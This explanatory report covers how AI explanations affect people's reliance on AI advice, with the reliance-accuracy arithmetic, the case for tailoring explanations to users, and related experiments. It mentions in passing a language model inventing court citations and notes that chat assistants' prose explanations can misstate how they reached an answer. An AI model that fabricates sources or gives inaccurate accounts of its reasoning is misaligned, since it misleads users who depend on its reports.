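# Fitting AI explanations and advice to individual users instead of maximising reliance

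## What explanations, advice and reliance mean

In an AI-assisted decision, a person sees an AI system's recommendation, an explanation of it, or both, and then makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist might read an X-ray alongside a program's diagnosis, or a child welfare worker might look at a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. In this field, an explanation is information for the user about why the system gave a particular output, such as which inputs counted most. Designers have often added explanations in the hope that people would accept more of the advice, and counted it a success when they did. Critics respond that the purpose of advice is to improve decisions, and many add that the explanation, or the whole form of help, should suit the person using it.

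### One decision from start to finish

Much of the research uses small tasks that anyone can attempt. In a common one, participants predict whether a person in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to 149 adults. One profile describes a married white man of 39 with an associate's degree, who works 24 hours a week in tech support and has no capital gains or losses.

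A participant first sees only these facts, in a table. She picks "$50,000 or less" or "more than $50,000" and rates her confidence from 0 to 6. Suppose she picks "more", because a married man of 39 with a technical job probably earns well. She then judges seven other profiles in the same way. In the second round, she sees the same man again, along with the model's prediction, "$50,000 or less", and a chart of the facts that pushed this prediction up or down. She might notice a long bar for the 24-hour week, realise that she had overlooked it, and switch. Or she might decide that the model underrates tech support, and stay with "more". Either way, she enters a final decision, rates her confidence again, and rates how likely the AI is to be right about this man.

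### What the explanation looks like

The chart in this example is a feature-importance explanation, which gives each fact about the case (each "feature") a weight for its part in the prediction. Khadar and colleagues used a waterfall plot. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the plot starts from the model's average output, and each row then moves the value up (red) or down (blue) until it reaches the output for this person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's average output is a 24% chance of earning more than $50,000. Being married adds 22 points, age adds 6, education adds 2, and working 24 hours a week subtracts 25. The total is 29%, so the model predicts "$50,000 or less".

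Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind the plot, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowing from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each fact as a player in a game and the prediction as the payout, which the players must share fairly. A player's fair share is the average change in the payout when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. The shares add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

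LIME, a slightly older method, does not guarantee that exact sum. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a patient for whom a model predicts flu. The doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To produce this list, LIME makes many copies of the case with some pieces missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The user sees the weights from that sum, which approximates the model only for cases similar to this one.

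The same method works on text. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) used it with a system that flags toxic internet comments. The interface highlighted the ten most important words in a comment and drew a bar for each. In one comment, a swear word had a weight of 0.829, and the next word on the list, "perfectly", had 0.030.

All of these charts describe the model, and a model can be wrong about the world. A user who sees that the 24-hour week pulled the estimate down can catch a mistake only if she knows something about what part-time tech support pays. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied how people bring in such knowledge, and compared LIME charts with example-based explanations. An example-based explanation shows the user the two most similar people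 from the model's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. If the AI got either of them wrong, the user has a reason to doubt its current prediction. Copying the true answer for the most similar person would have given only 63% accuracy on the income task, so participants had to judge how alike the people really were.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have led to a different output. For the man in tech support, it might read "If he worked 45 hours a week, the model would have predicted more than $50,000" (again an invented example). LIME and SHAP explain why the system produced its output, while a counterfactual addresses what Nimmo and colleagues list as "why not" and "what if" questions.

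A chat assistant such as ChatGPT gives its explanation in ordinary prose. A user can paste in the profile, get back a guess with a paragraph about part-time hours and typical salaries, and ask a follow-up question. The assistant generates that paragraph in the same way as the rest of its reply. No separate procedure measures which facts influenced the guess, so the paragraph can be sensible but inaccurate about how the assistant reached it. The usual research methods also suit chat poorly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that researchers have mostly studied tasks with a fixed right answer and advice that people accept or reject, while the output of generative AI often has no single right answer.

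### Following the AI when it is right and when it is wrong

Reliance is how often a person's final decision follows the AI's recommendation. Whether following was a good idea depends on whether the AI was right, which gives four cases:

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

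A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis is overrelying on it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and the patient may die as a result. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Complementarity means that, over many decisions, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either is alone. In an early version of the income task, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. A pair that reached 72% would have clearly improved on the person alone, but complementarity would have required more than 75%.

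Reliance is harder to measure than the table suggests. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But people often reach the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from those cases. Many researchers therefore use the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's.

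None of these three measures considers whether the advice was correct. Researchers who want to account for this look at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

Studies define even "overreliance" differently. If a participant guesses wrong, the AI makes the same mistake, and she leaves her answer alone, that is overreliance under the broad definition in the table. Khadar and colleagues would not count it, because they required a person to abandon a correct answer to match the AI. Overreliance percentages from two experiments may therefore not be comparable.

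### How the experiments work

A typical experiment starts with instructions and a few practice cases with feedback, moves on to the main decisions, and ends with a questionnaire. Researchers compare different kinds of support by varying them across participants or decisions. To learn what an explanation adds, they need a condition in which people see the AI's prediction without the explanation. Khadar and colleagues left that condition out, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require explanations. Their results are therefore about advice and explanations combined.

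Researchers also have to choose whether participants see the AI's advice from the start or decide first and then get a chance to revise. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first, since most of the finer measures need that first answer. Chen and colleagues note that many real systems do not work this way, and that committing to an answer may make people less willing to follow the AI. Some designers want that effect, and deciding first is a standard form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice.

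Two other common research practices affect how to interpret the results. Of the same 22 studies, 20 used lay people rather than professionals, often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Researchers also tend to pick cases where the AI does badly, because they need enough errors to see how people react. Chen and colleagues' income model was right 80.8% of the time in general, but 62.5% of the time on the cases their participants saw. The gap was wider in Khadar and colleagues' study, where the AI was right about 88% of the time in general, but on only four of the eight cases shown. A participant who follows such a model as often as its general accuracy justifies will make far more mistakes in the experiment than in ordinary use.

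### Trust and understanding

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so people can have one without the other. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of it and still overrule it on a case they know well. Khadar and colleagues measured trust with a standard questionnaire before and after people used the AI. But researchers don't use the terms consistently. Zhang and colleagues wrote about "trust" but measured how often people switched to the AI's answer, which this report calls reliance.

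Understanding is a separate concept, which Nimmo and colleagues divide into perceived and actual understanding. A user can find a chart clear but misread it. She can also read it correctly and know what influenced the model's output without knowing whether that output is right.

### What researchers measure about users

A user characteristic is a property of the user that might change how support works for them. Age, gender and education are the easiest to collect. Expertise in the subject, such as a radiologist's knowledge of X-rays, is much harder to study with crowd workers. The income task was popular partly because it requires no such expertise.

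Knowledge of AI is a separate matter, which researchers may measure by asking people to rate themselves, asking how many hours they have spent on machine learning, or setting a test. Khadar and colleagues did all three. Their test had ten multiple-choice questions, for example on what the "black box problem" is. Self-ratings correlated with test scores at only 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement), so a system that asks users how much they know about AI may sort them quite differently from one that tests them.

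Most studies measure personality using the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and interest in new experiences), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and trust) and neuroticism (sensitivity to stress). Khadar and colleagues used a 44-item questionnaire, while Nimmo and colleagues used a ten-item one, which is quicker but less precise.

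Need for cognition measures how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. One item, quoted in *Need for affect, need for cognition, and the desire for independence*, is "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which people rate from "extremely uncharacteristic" to "extremely characteristic" of themselves. The psychologists Cacioppo and Petty built the original 34-item scale by keeping the items that separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, cut a later 18-item version to six items, which people completed in about 43 seconds on average. The trait is distinct from ability. Scores on the short scale correlated at 0.26 with a test of careful reasoning and at 0.45 with openness.

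### Two claims that people run together

Some researchers argue that raising reliance is the wrong aim. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that earlier research concentrated on getting people to follow advice as much as possible. The reason, as Ribeiro and colleagues argued when they introduced LIME, was that people will not use a model they do not trust. Zhang and colleagues objected that raising trust in a poor model deceives its users. They proposed calibrating trust instead, so that people trust the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is not.

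The other claim, also older than the current debate, is that support should fit the person. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a machine learning specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a lay person may prefer a few weighted facts. Tailoring means giving users different explanations or forms of support based on their characteristics. Adaptive support changes from one decision to the next, according to the case, the user or both.

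Someone can accept the claim about aims and reject the claim about fit. A hospital might care only about correct diagnoses, find that nearly all its doctors do best when asked to decide before seeing the AI's advice, and give everyone the same screen. Conversely, a company could match its explanations to each customer's personality purely to get customers to accept more of its recommendations.

Differences between users justify tailoring only when there is a crossover, meaning that one form of support is best for one group and another form is best for another group. An older user, for example, may be slower with every kind of chart but still do best with the same chart as everyone else, in which case tailoring the chart would not help. Even when there is a crossover, a system has to work out which group a user belongs to, from a questionnaire or the user's behaviour, and be right often enough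 to make up for the users it misclassifies.

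## Why more reliance is not the aim, and when fitting support to the person can help

Maximising reliance on AI is the wrong aim because people take advice in order to decide well. Every AI system is sometimes wrong, so a person who always follows its advice will sometimes decide badly. How well she decides depends on which advice she follows, not just how often she follows it. A designer who knows only that an explanation made people follow the AI more therefore doesn't know whether it helped them.

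Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems make mistakes. How reliance affects decision quality is a matter of arithmetic, which partly supports both sides. The premise about purpose is the most debatable, because people and organisations want more from a decision than a correct answer.

### Which advice people follow

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. Let p be the AI's accuracy, C the share of its right advice that a person follows, and W the share of its wrong advice that she follows. She reaches the right answer either by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. So:

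accuracy = p·C + (1 − p)·(1 − W)

Her overall reliance is p·C + (1 − p)·W.

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. One user follows 78% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, so C and W are both 0.78. Her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.22, or about 0.61. Another user follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. He also follows 78% of the advice overall, but his accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A company that logged only how often people accepted its recommendations would see no difference between them, although she makes about 39 mistakes in every 100 decisions and he makes 22.

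Anyone who followed this AI without exception would be right 70% of the time. Each time a person overrides wrong advice she gains a right decision, and each time she overrides right advice she loses one. She therefore beats the AI only if she overrides wrong advice more often than right advice:

(1 − p)·(1 − W) > p·(1 − C)

In the example, the woman overrides wrong advice in 6.6% of her decisions and right advice in 15.4%, and ends up about nine points below the AI. The man's figures are 15% and 7%, so he ends up eight points above it.

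As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person to improve on its answers, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person must be more than 2.3 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. That ratio must be more than nine if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 19 if it is right 95% of the time. The man in the example has a ratio of five, so he improves on the 70% AI but would lower the accuracy of a 90% AI to 86%.

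### Separating how much from how well

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that treats the amount of reliance and its quality as two dimensions. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it seven times. If she follows exactly the seven right recommendations, she gets all ten decisions right. If she follows all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, she gets four right. The same 70% reliance can therefore produce accuracy from 40% to 100%.

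The paper's chart plots accuracy against reliance and shows the best and worst possible accuracy at each level of reliance. Each experimental group is a point on the chart, and the effect of adding an explanation is a movement from one point to another. In an invented example, two explanations each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is 70% accurate. With the first, reliance falls from 50% to 30% and people follow only correct advice. With the second, reliance rises from 50% to 90% and every override is a mistake. Reporting only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good, while reporting only reliance would show a large fall and a large rise without revealing that both had helped.

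The framework also shows that underreliance and overreliance limit people differently. If an AI is right in a proportion p of cases, someone who follows it in less than 2p − 1 of cases cannot beat it, however good her judgement. The minimum is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who relies on the AI too much can still beat it, as long as she sometimes overrides it and chooses those cases well.

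The framework can show when people follow advice almost at random. Schoeffer and colleagues used it to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which participants followed about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Their figures imply that participants followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. Final accuracy was 61.5%, slightly lower than if participants had followed the same share of recommendations at random. Interactive explanations barely changed this.

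Following an AI about as often as it is right does not help much if people follow it in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Schoeffer, the AI was right 57.1% of the time, and participants who saw no explanations followed it 59.6% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features brought reliance to 56.5%, closer to the AI's accuracy, but the share of correct decisions fell from 59.5% to 58%. That fall is small and may be noise, but the closer match did not improve decisions.

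Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a single score for the quality of reliance, from 0 (the worst possible accuracy at a given level of reliance) to 1 (the best). They recommend it for comparing studies, but the score also depends on how accurate the AI is. A person following advice at random would score about 0.33 with the AI in Liu's experiment and about 0.43 with the one in Schoeffer's. Reporting C and W avoids this problem.

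Luck can also look like skill when there are few decisions. If someone follows seven of ten recommendations, chosen at random, she has an 18.3% chance of beating a 70% accurate AI. Luck affects averages over many participants much less than it would affect a hospital's assessment of one doctor on ten cases.

### When more reliance does help

Designers who want people to follow the AI more can use the same formula to support their case. If a person cannot tell right advice from wrong, C and W are equal, and her accuracy rises linearly with her reliance. With a 70% accurate AI, going from 50% reliance to 90% raises her accuracy from 50% to 66%. Full reliance raises it to 70%, the AI's own accuracy, which is the most she can reach this way.

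The reply also holds when people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more often raises accuracy whenever p times the rise in C (how often they follow correct advice) exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in W (how often they follow wrong advice). With a 70% accurate AI, C could rise by 5 points and W by 10, and people would make slightly more right decisions. With a 90% accurate AI, the same would be true if W rose by 40 points. Evidence that an explanation increases overreliance therefore does not by itself show that it makes decisions worse.

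Experiments that oversample the AI's errors can therefore understate how much blind reliance would help in ordinary use. Khadar and colleagues used an even mix of right and wrong advice, so following it blindly would add as many errors as it avoided. At their model's usual accuracy of about 88%, each extra ten percentage points of blind reliance would raise accuracy by 7.6 points. An explanation that only made people more compliant could therefore improve accuracy in ordinary use but show no benefit in the experiment.

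Most people know something about the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a typical participant was right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. A participant who handed a random half of the cases to the AI and decided the rest herself would be right about 70% of the time, and she would do better by handing over more. She could exceed 75% only if she knew which cases to keep.

More reliance therefore improves accuracy, up to the AI's own level, if the AI is more accurate than people and they cannot pick out its errors. But an organisation in that position that cared only about accuracy on these decisions could remove the human step and save the salary. Organisations that keep a person in place usually want that person to catch the AI's failures, so W matters more to them than overall reliance. Some errors also do more harm than others. A doctor who accepts a false all-clear may leave a cancer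 untreated, while one who overrides a correct all-clear may order an unnecessary biopsy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that their framework works with scores that penalise following wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice. A designer using such a score might reject an explanation that raises plain accuracy.

### What people want besides accuracy

Reliance can cause harm even when it does not make today's decisions less accurate. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues list several such harms that concern large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. They distinguish overreliance, which happens on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a habit of letting the system do what one could do oneself. A doctor who lets an AI read every scan may make no more mistakes this year but be less able to read one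 alone in five years.

One objection is that few people regret losing speed at mental arithmetic to the calculator. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that arithmetic is a narrow skill and calculators are almost always right. People use chat assistants for reasoning, writing and judgement, where the assistants are less dependable and a loss of skill would spread to many other activities, including checking the assistant's answers. The point about dependability weakens as the systems improve, but a loss of skill would still affect just as many activities.

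People who rely on an AI can also be held responsible for its mistakes. Lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations invented by a language model had to answer for them. Reliance carries a further risk when many organisations buy the same system. If staff at each hospital accept its output without checking it, all the hospitals will make the same mistake at once, whereas doctors working independently would have made different ones.

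Ibrahim and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that better AI will solve the problem. They argue that a more capable system's errors are harder to spot because its output is more convincing, and that law and society will continue to require human oversight. This argument is weak if the aim is accuracy, since someone who blindly follows a 95% accurate system makes fewer mistakes than someone who carefully checks a 70% accurate one. It is much stronger in settings where one rare failure could be disastrous, because a person who has followed good advice a thousand times may have lost the habit and the ability to question it.

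It is unclear how common these harms are. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the documented cases are often isolated, which they attribute to a lack of good measures. That would explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the harms are common. They used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents over the past decade, but the database contains only what someone chose to report. They also cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model's help produced less diverse ideas, even after they stopped using it.

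C and W have no meaning when a question has no right answer, such as whether to change careers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, so that a user has overrelied if she relied on the assistant and did not achieve what she wanted. But good decisions can turn out badly. A woman who takes sound advice to change jobs would count as having overrelied if her new employer then went bankrupt.

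### Evidence instead of a recommendation

One response to overreliance is to stop making recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never offers an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 at a talk which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster. He argues that nearly all current systems work like Bluster. They pick an answer and defend it, and give little further help to a user who is not convinced.

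Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible categories. The tool highlights three likely ones without ranking them, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then see the evidence for and against melanoma. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing does not go this far, because making the doctor decide first only delays the system's answer, and the system still gives evidence for that one answer.

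Miller bases the design on research showing that experts tend to reach a few likely options by intuition and then test them. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Ordinary explanations help little with that search because they mostly list reasons why the recommendation is correct.

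He admits his approach takes more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with substantial stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. For decisions made at scale, he accepts that recommendations may be best.

In *Towards the New XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report what they believe was the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was right about six of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the AI's answer. To calculate the evidence for a high price, for example, the researchers took the probability of a fact about the house, such as its age, if the price were high, and divided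 it by the probability of that fact if the price were not high. The logarithm of this ratio is positive when the fact supports a high price and negative when it counts against one.

People who saw only the evidence agreed with the AI on 53% of the houses it got wrong, compared with 74% in the group that saw recommendations. But they also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% against 18%). They took no longer, and they did slightly better on a score that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong (0.27 against 0.29, where lower is better).

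Whether it is better to show evidence than a recommendation depends on the AI's accuracy. The evidence group agreed with right answers 6.6 percentage points less often than the recommendation group, and with wrong answers 20.6 points less often. If those differences held elsewhere and every avoided error became a right answer, the two designs would lead to equally many right decisions with an AI that was right about 76% of the time. The second assumption favours evidence, because someone choosing among three prices can avoid one wrong answer and still pick another. With a more accurate AI, recommendations would lead to more right decisions. Evidence can also mislead as badly as a recommendation. In a follow-up in which participants explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for one house judged its price to be medium when it was high.

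In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who received one, but took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, which in a criminal investigation would mean more false accusations. Those who saw only evidence needed about as much evidence as people with no AI.

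Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but participants without AI were already very cautious, so a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of such puzzles, so this is little evidence about radiologists or detectives.

### What tailoring can gain

Designers could give every user evaluative AI, or require every user to decide before seeing the advice. Tailoring makes sense only if different groups do better with different kinds of support and the system can identify which group a user belongs to.

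The possible benefit is easy to define. Find the form of support that works best for each group, and average the results over everyone. Then subtract the average result of the best single form:

gain from tailoring = average of each group's best result − best average result of any single form

Suppose a tool has two equally large groups of users and two forms of explanation, with these invented accuracies:

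| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form A for everyone** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Form B for everyone** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| **Best form for each group** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

Tailoring gains 0.775 − 0.725 = 0.05, or five more right decisions in every 100. The right comparison is with form B, because that is the best the tool could do without knowing anything about its users. Measured against form A, tailoring would appear to gain 7.5 points, but a third of that would come from switching everyone to B.

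If form A instead gave the groups 0.90 and 0.60, and form B gave them 0.80 and 0.55, the groups would be 25 to 30 points apart, and A's advantage would be twice as large in group 1 as in group 2. A statistical test might well show that the effect of the explanation depends on the group. But both groups would do better with A, so tailoring would gain nothing. This would be true however far apart the groups were, because without a crossover the same form is best for both.

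This reasoning is older than explainable AI. *Learning Styles*, a review from educational psychology, applies it to the idea that teachers should match their methods to each student's learning style. To support that idea, researchers would have to randomly assign students of each style to different methods, give everyone the same final test, and find that the best method for one style was not the best for another. In medical statistics, *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) defines the benefit in the same way, as the result of an ideal individual rule minus that of the best single treatment. It points out that even when patients respond differently to a drug, the ideal rule may still give them all the same one. Researchers are still working on how to test for such benefits, for example in *A Statistical Test for the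 Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026).

The size of the gain depends on more than whether the lines cross. According to *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024), it also depends on how much people's results vary under the same form of support, how closely their results under one form track their results under another, and how far apart the forms are on average. If the people who do well with charts also do well with text, few will need a different form from everyone else. If one form is far better on average, few people will do better with another.

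The same work reports that adding options can reduce the gain from tailoring. If the first example also had a form C that gave the two groups 0.79 and 0.76, giving everyone C would average 0.775. Tailoring would give group 1 form A and group 2 form C, for an average of 0.78, so the gain would drop from five points to half a point. A designer with a limited budget might do better to look for a form like C than to build a system that sorts users.

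Experimental results also tend to exaggerate the gain. Even if two forms are equally good for everyone, chance will make one look better in some groups and the other look better in the rest, so the formula will give a positive gain. This false gain grows as a researcher compares more groups and forms. To avoid it, she has to pick the best form for each group using one set of people and test the choice on another.

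### What sorting errors cost

The formula assumes that the system classifies every user correctly. Suppose it classifies only 80% correctly, with the same error rate in both groups. Users in group 1 then average 0.78 instead of 0.80, because a fifth of them get form B, and users in group 2 average 0.72 instead of 0.75. The overall average is 0.75, so the gain over giving everyone form B halves to 0.025. At 60% accuracy, the average is 0.725, the same as giving everyone form B, and below 60% tailoring does worse than that.

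A more careful system could avoid the harm by defaulting to form B and giving form A only to users it was more than 60% sure belonged to group 1. If its confidence were well founded, its average results would never be worse than those from giving everyone form B. But when the evidence about users is poor, the system will give nearly everyone form B, so building it will bring little benefit.

Sorting also creates burdens that the formula leaves out. Someone has to write and maintain several forms of support, and users have to fill in a questionnaire or let the system watch them. A gain of one or two points may not justify this for a shopping site, although it could for a cancer clinic.

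### The case against one-size-fits-all explanations

In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues argue that systems should tailor their explanations by learning to whom, when and how to explain themselves. Studies have found that explanations are not always wanted or useful. This depends partly on the type of system and the stakes, but users of the same system also differ, and there is evidence that their abilities and personalities affect which explanations help them.

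They describe a loop in which the system observes the user, for example through her clicks or eye movements, infers something about her, adjusts its explanations, and goes on observing. They separate lasting traits, such as reading ability, from passing states, such as confusion, and argue that a system needs information about both. If a tutoring program detects only that an explanation has confused a student, it may stop offering explanations. If it also has a record that she finds reading difficult, it can offer a version with less text. But if it has only that record, it may cut text that she was managing well.

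The studies that Conati and colleagues draw on support their premises unevenly. Several show that people with different traits prefer different explanations, but people don't always benefit from the explanations they prefer. In a study of recommender systems by Tsai and Brusilovsky, which Conati and colleagues cite, the explanations that users preferred, visual or textual, were not the ones that worked better for them. The tutoring studies from Conati's own group are more relevant, because they compared how students with different traits fared with and without explanations. Even so, the benefits that Conati and colleagues count include trust and confidence as well as performance. A crossover in trust would not justify tailoring explanations to improve decisions, since people can trust a system more without making better decisions.

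Researchers have tested whether a system can identify users' traits early enough to tailor support to them. A classifier using eye-tracking data from people choosing music distinguished high from low need for cognition with 67% accuracy, but only after most of the session, when there was little left to tailor. In the tutoring program, another classifier predicted reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds of eye-tracking. Conscientiousness was easier to predict, with logs of students' actions allowing 85% accuracy after about two minutes, in tasks that usually lasted more than 15 minutes.

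In the invented example with forms A and B, 68% accuracy would reduce the five-point gain to one point, and 85% would reduce it to about three. Real systems will have different numbers, and a trait that is easy to detect may not matter. Eye-tracking also requires equipment and permission that ordinary websites lack.

A simpler option is to let users choose their own explanations. Conati and colleagues object that people often do not want to customise software or do not know how. They add that the explanations users prefer are not always the most effective for them, which is a further reason for the system to take the lead in tailoring explanations. They would still leave the final choice to the user. That is sensible, but it limits the gain, because some users who would do better with text will switch back to the charts they like.

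Each kind of evidence can test only some of the premises:

| Premise | Evidence that can test it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| More reliance does not guarantee better decisions | Experiments that measure C and W separately, with and without explanations | Whether different users need different explanations |
| People differ in how they respond to support | Studies that relate users' traits to their reliance, trust or understanding | Whether another form would suit any of them better |
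| The best form differs between groups | Experiments that assign forms at random and compare results within each group | Whether a system can identify the groups |
| A system can sort users well enough | Tests of how early and how accurately it predicts the relevant trait | Whether acting on the prediction improves decisions |
| Tailoring beats the best single form | Trials that compare adaptive support with that form on new users | Whether the result holds for other tasks and users |

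Studies of professionals can show whether these results hold for people who have expertise and face real consequences. Surveys can show what users want and whether they would accept being profiled, but not which explanations improve their decisions.

Trials of adaptive support test several premises together, so a good result would be strong evidence if the comparison is fair. In the example with forms A and B, assigning forms at random would give an average accuracy of 0.7125, while a system that sorted users correctly only 60% of the time would reach 0.725. Its designers might report that personalisation works, although giving everyone form B would also have reached 0.725.

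## Experiments on what explanations do to reliance and accuracy

Critics of maximising reliance drew much of their early evidence from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In its experiment, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. In most earlier experiments the AI had been clearly better than its users, so anything that made people follow it more also tended to make them more accurate. Here, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

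*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, it would therefore have been better to leave the decision to the stronger partner than to combine the two.

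The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

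Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. But the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. Their results varied greatly, so an average effect near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which also found that explanations often do not improve on the AI's prediction alone. Both meta-analyses are too old to provide much evidence about explanations written by large language models.

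### Explanations written by language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested such explanations on RAVEN puzzles and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. A RAVEN puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the solver must choose from eight candidates.

In their first experiment, 27 master's students answered each RAVEN puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

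In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw one of these forms of support:

- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with a language model's written explanation
- the answer with a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected the AI's output
- the answer with the AI's probability for each candidate

The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong answer from the AI and chose the right one, which is harder than just overriding the AI. Each group had 20 students, so each had 80 chances to recover. Students with the written explanation recovered 13 times (16.2%), and students with the probabilities recovered 30 times (37.5%).

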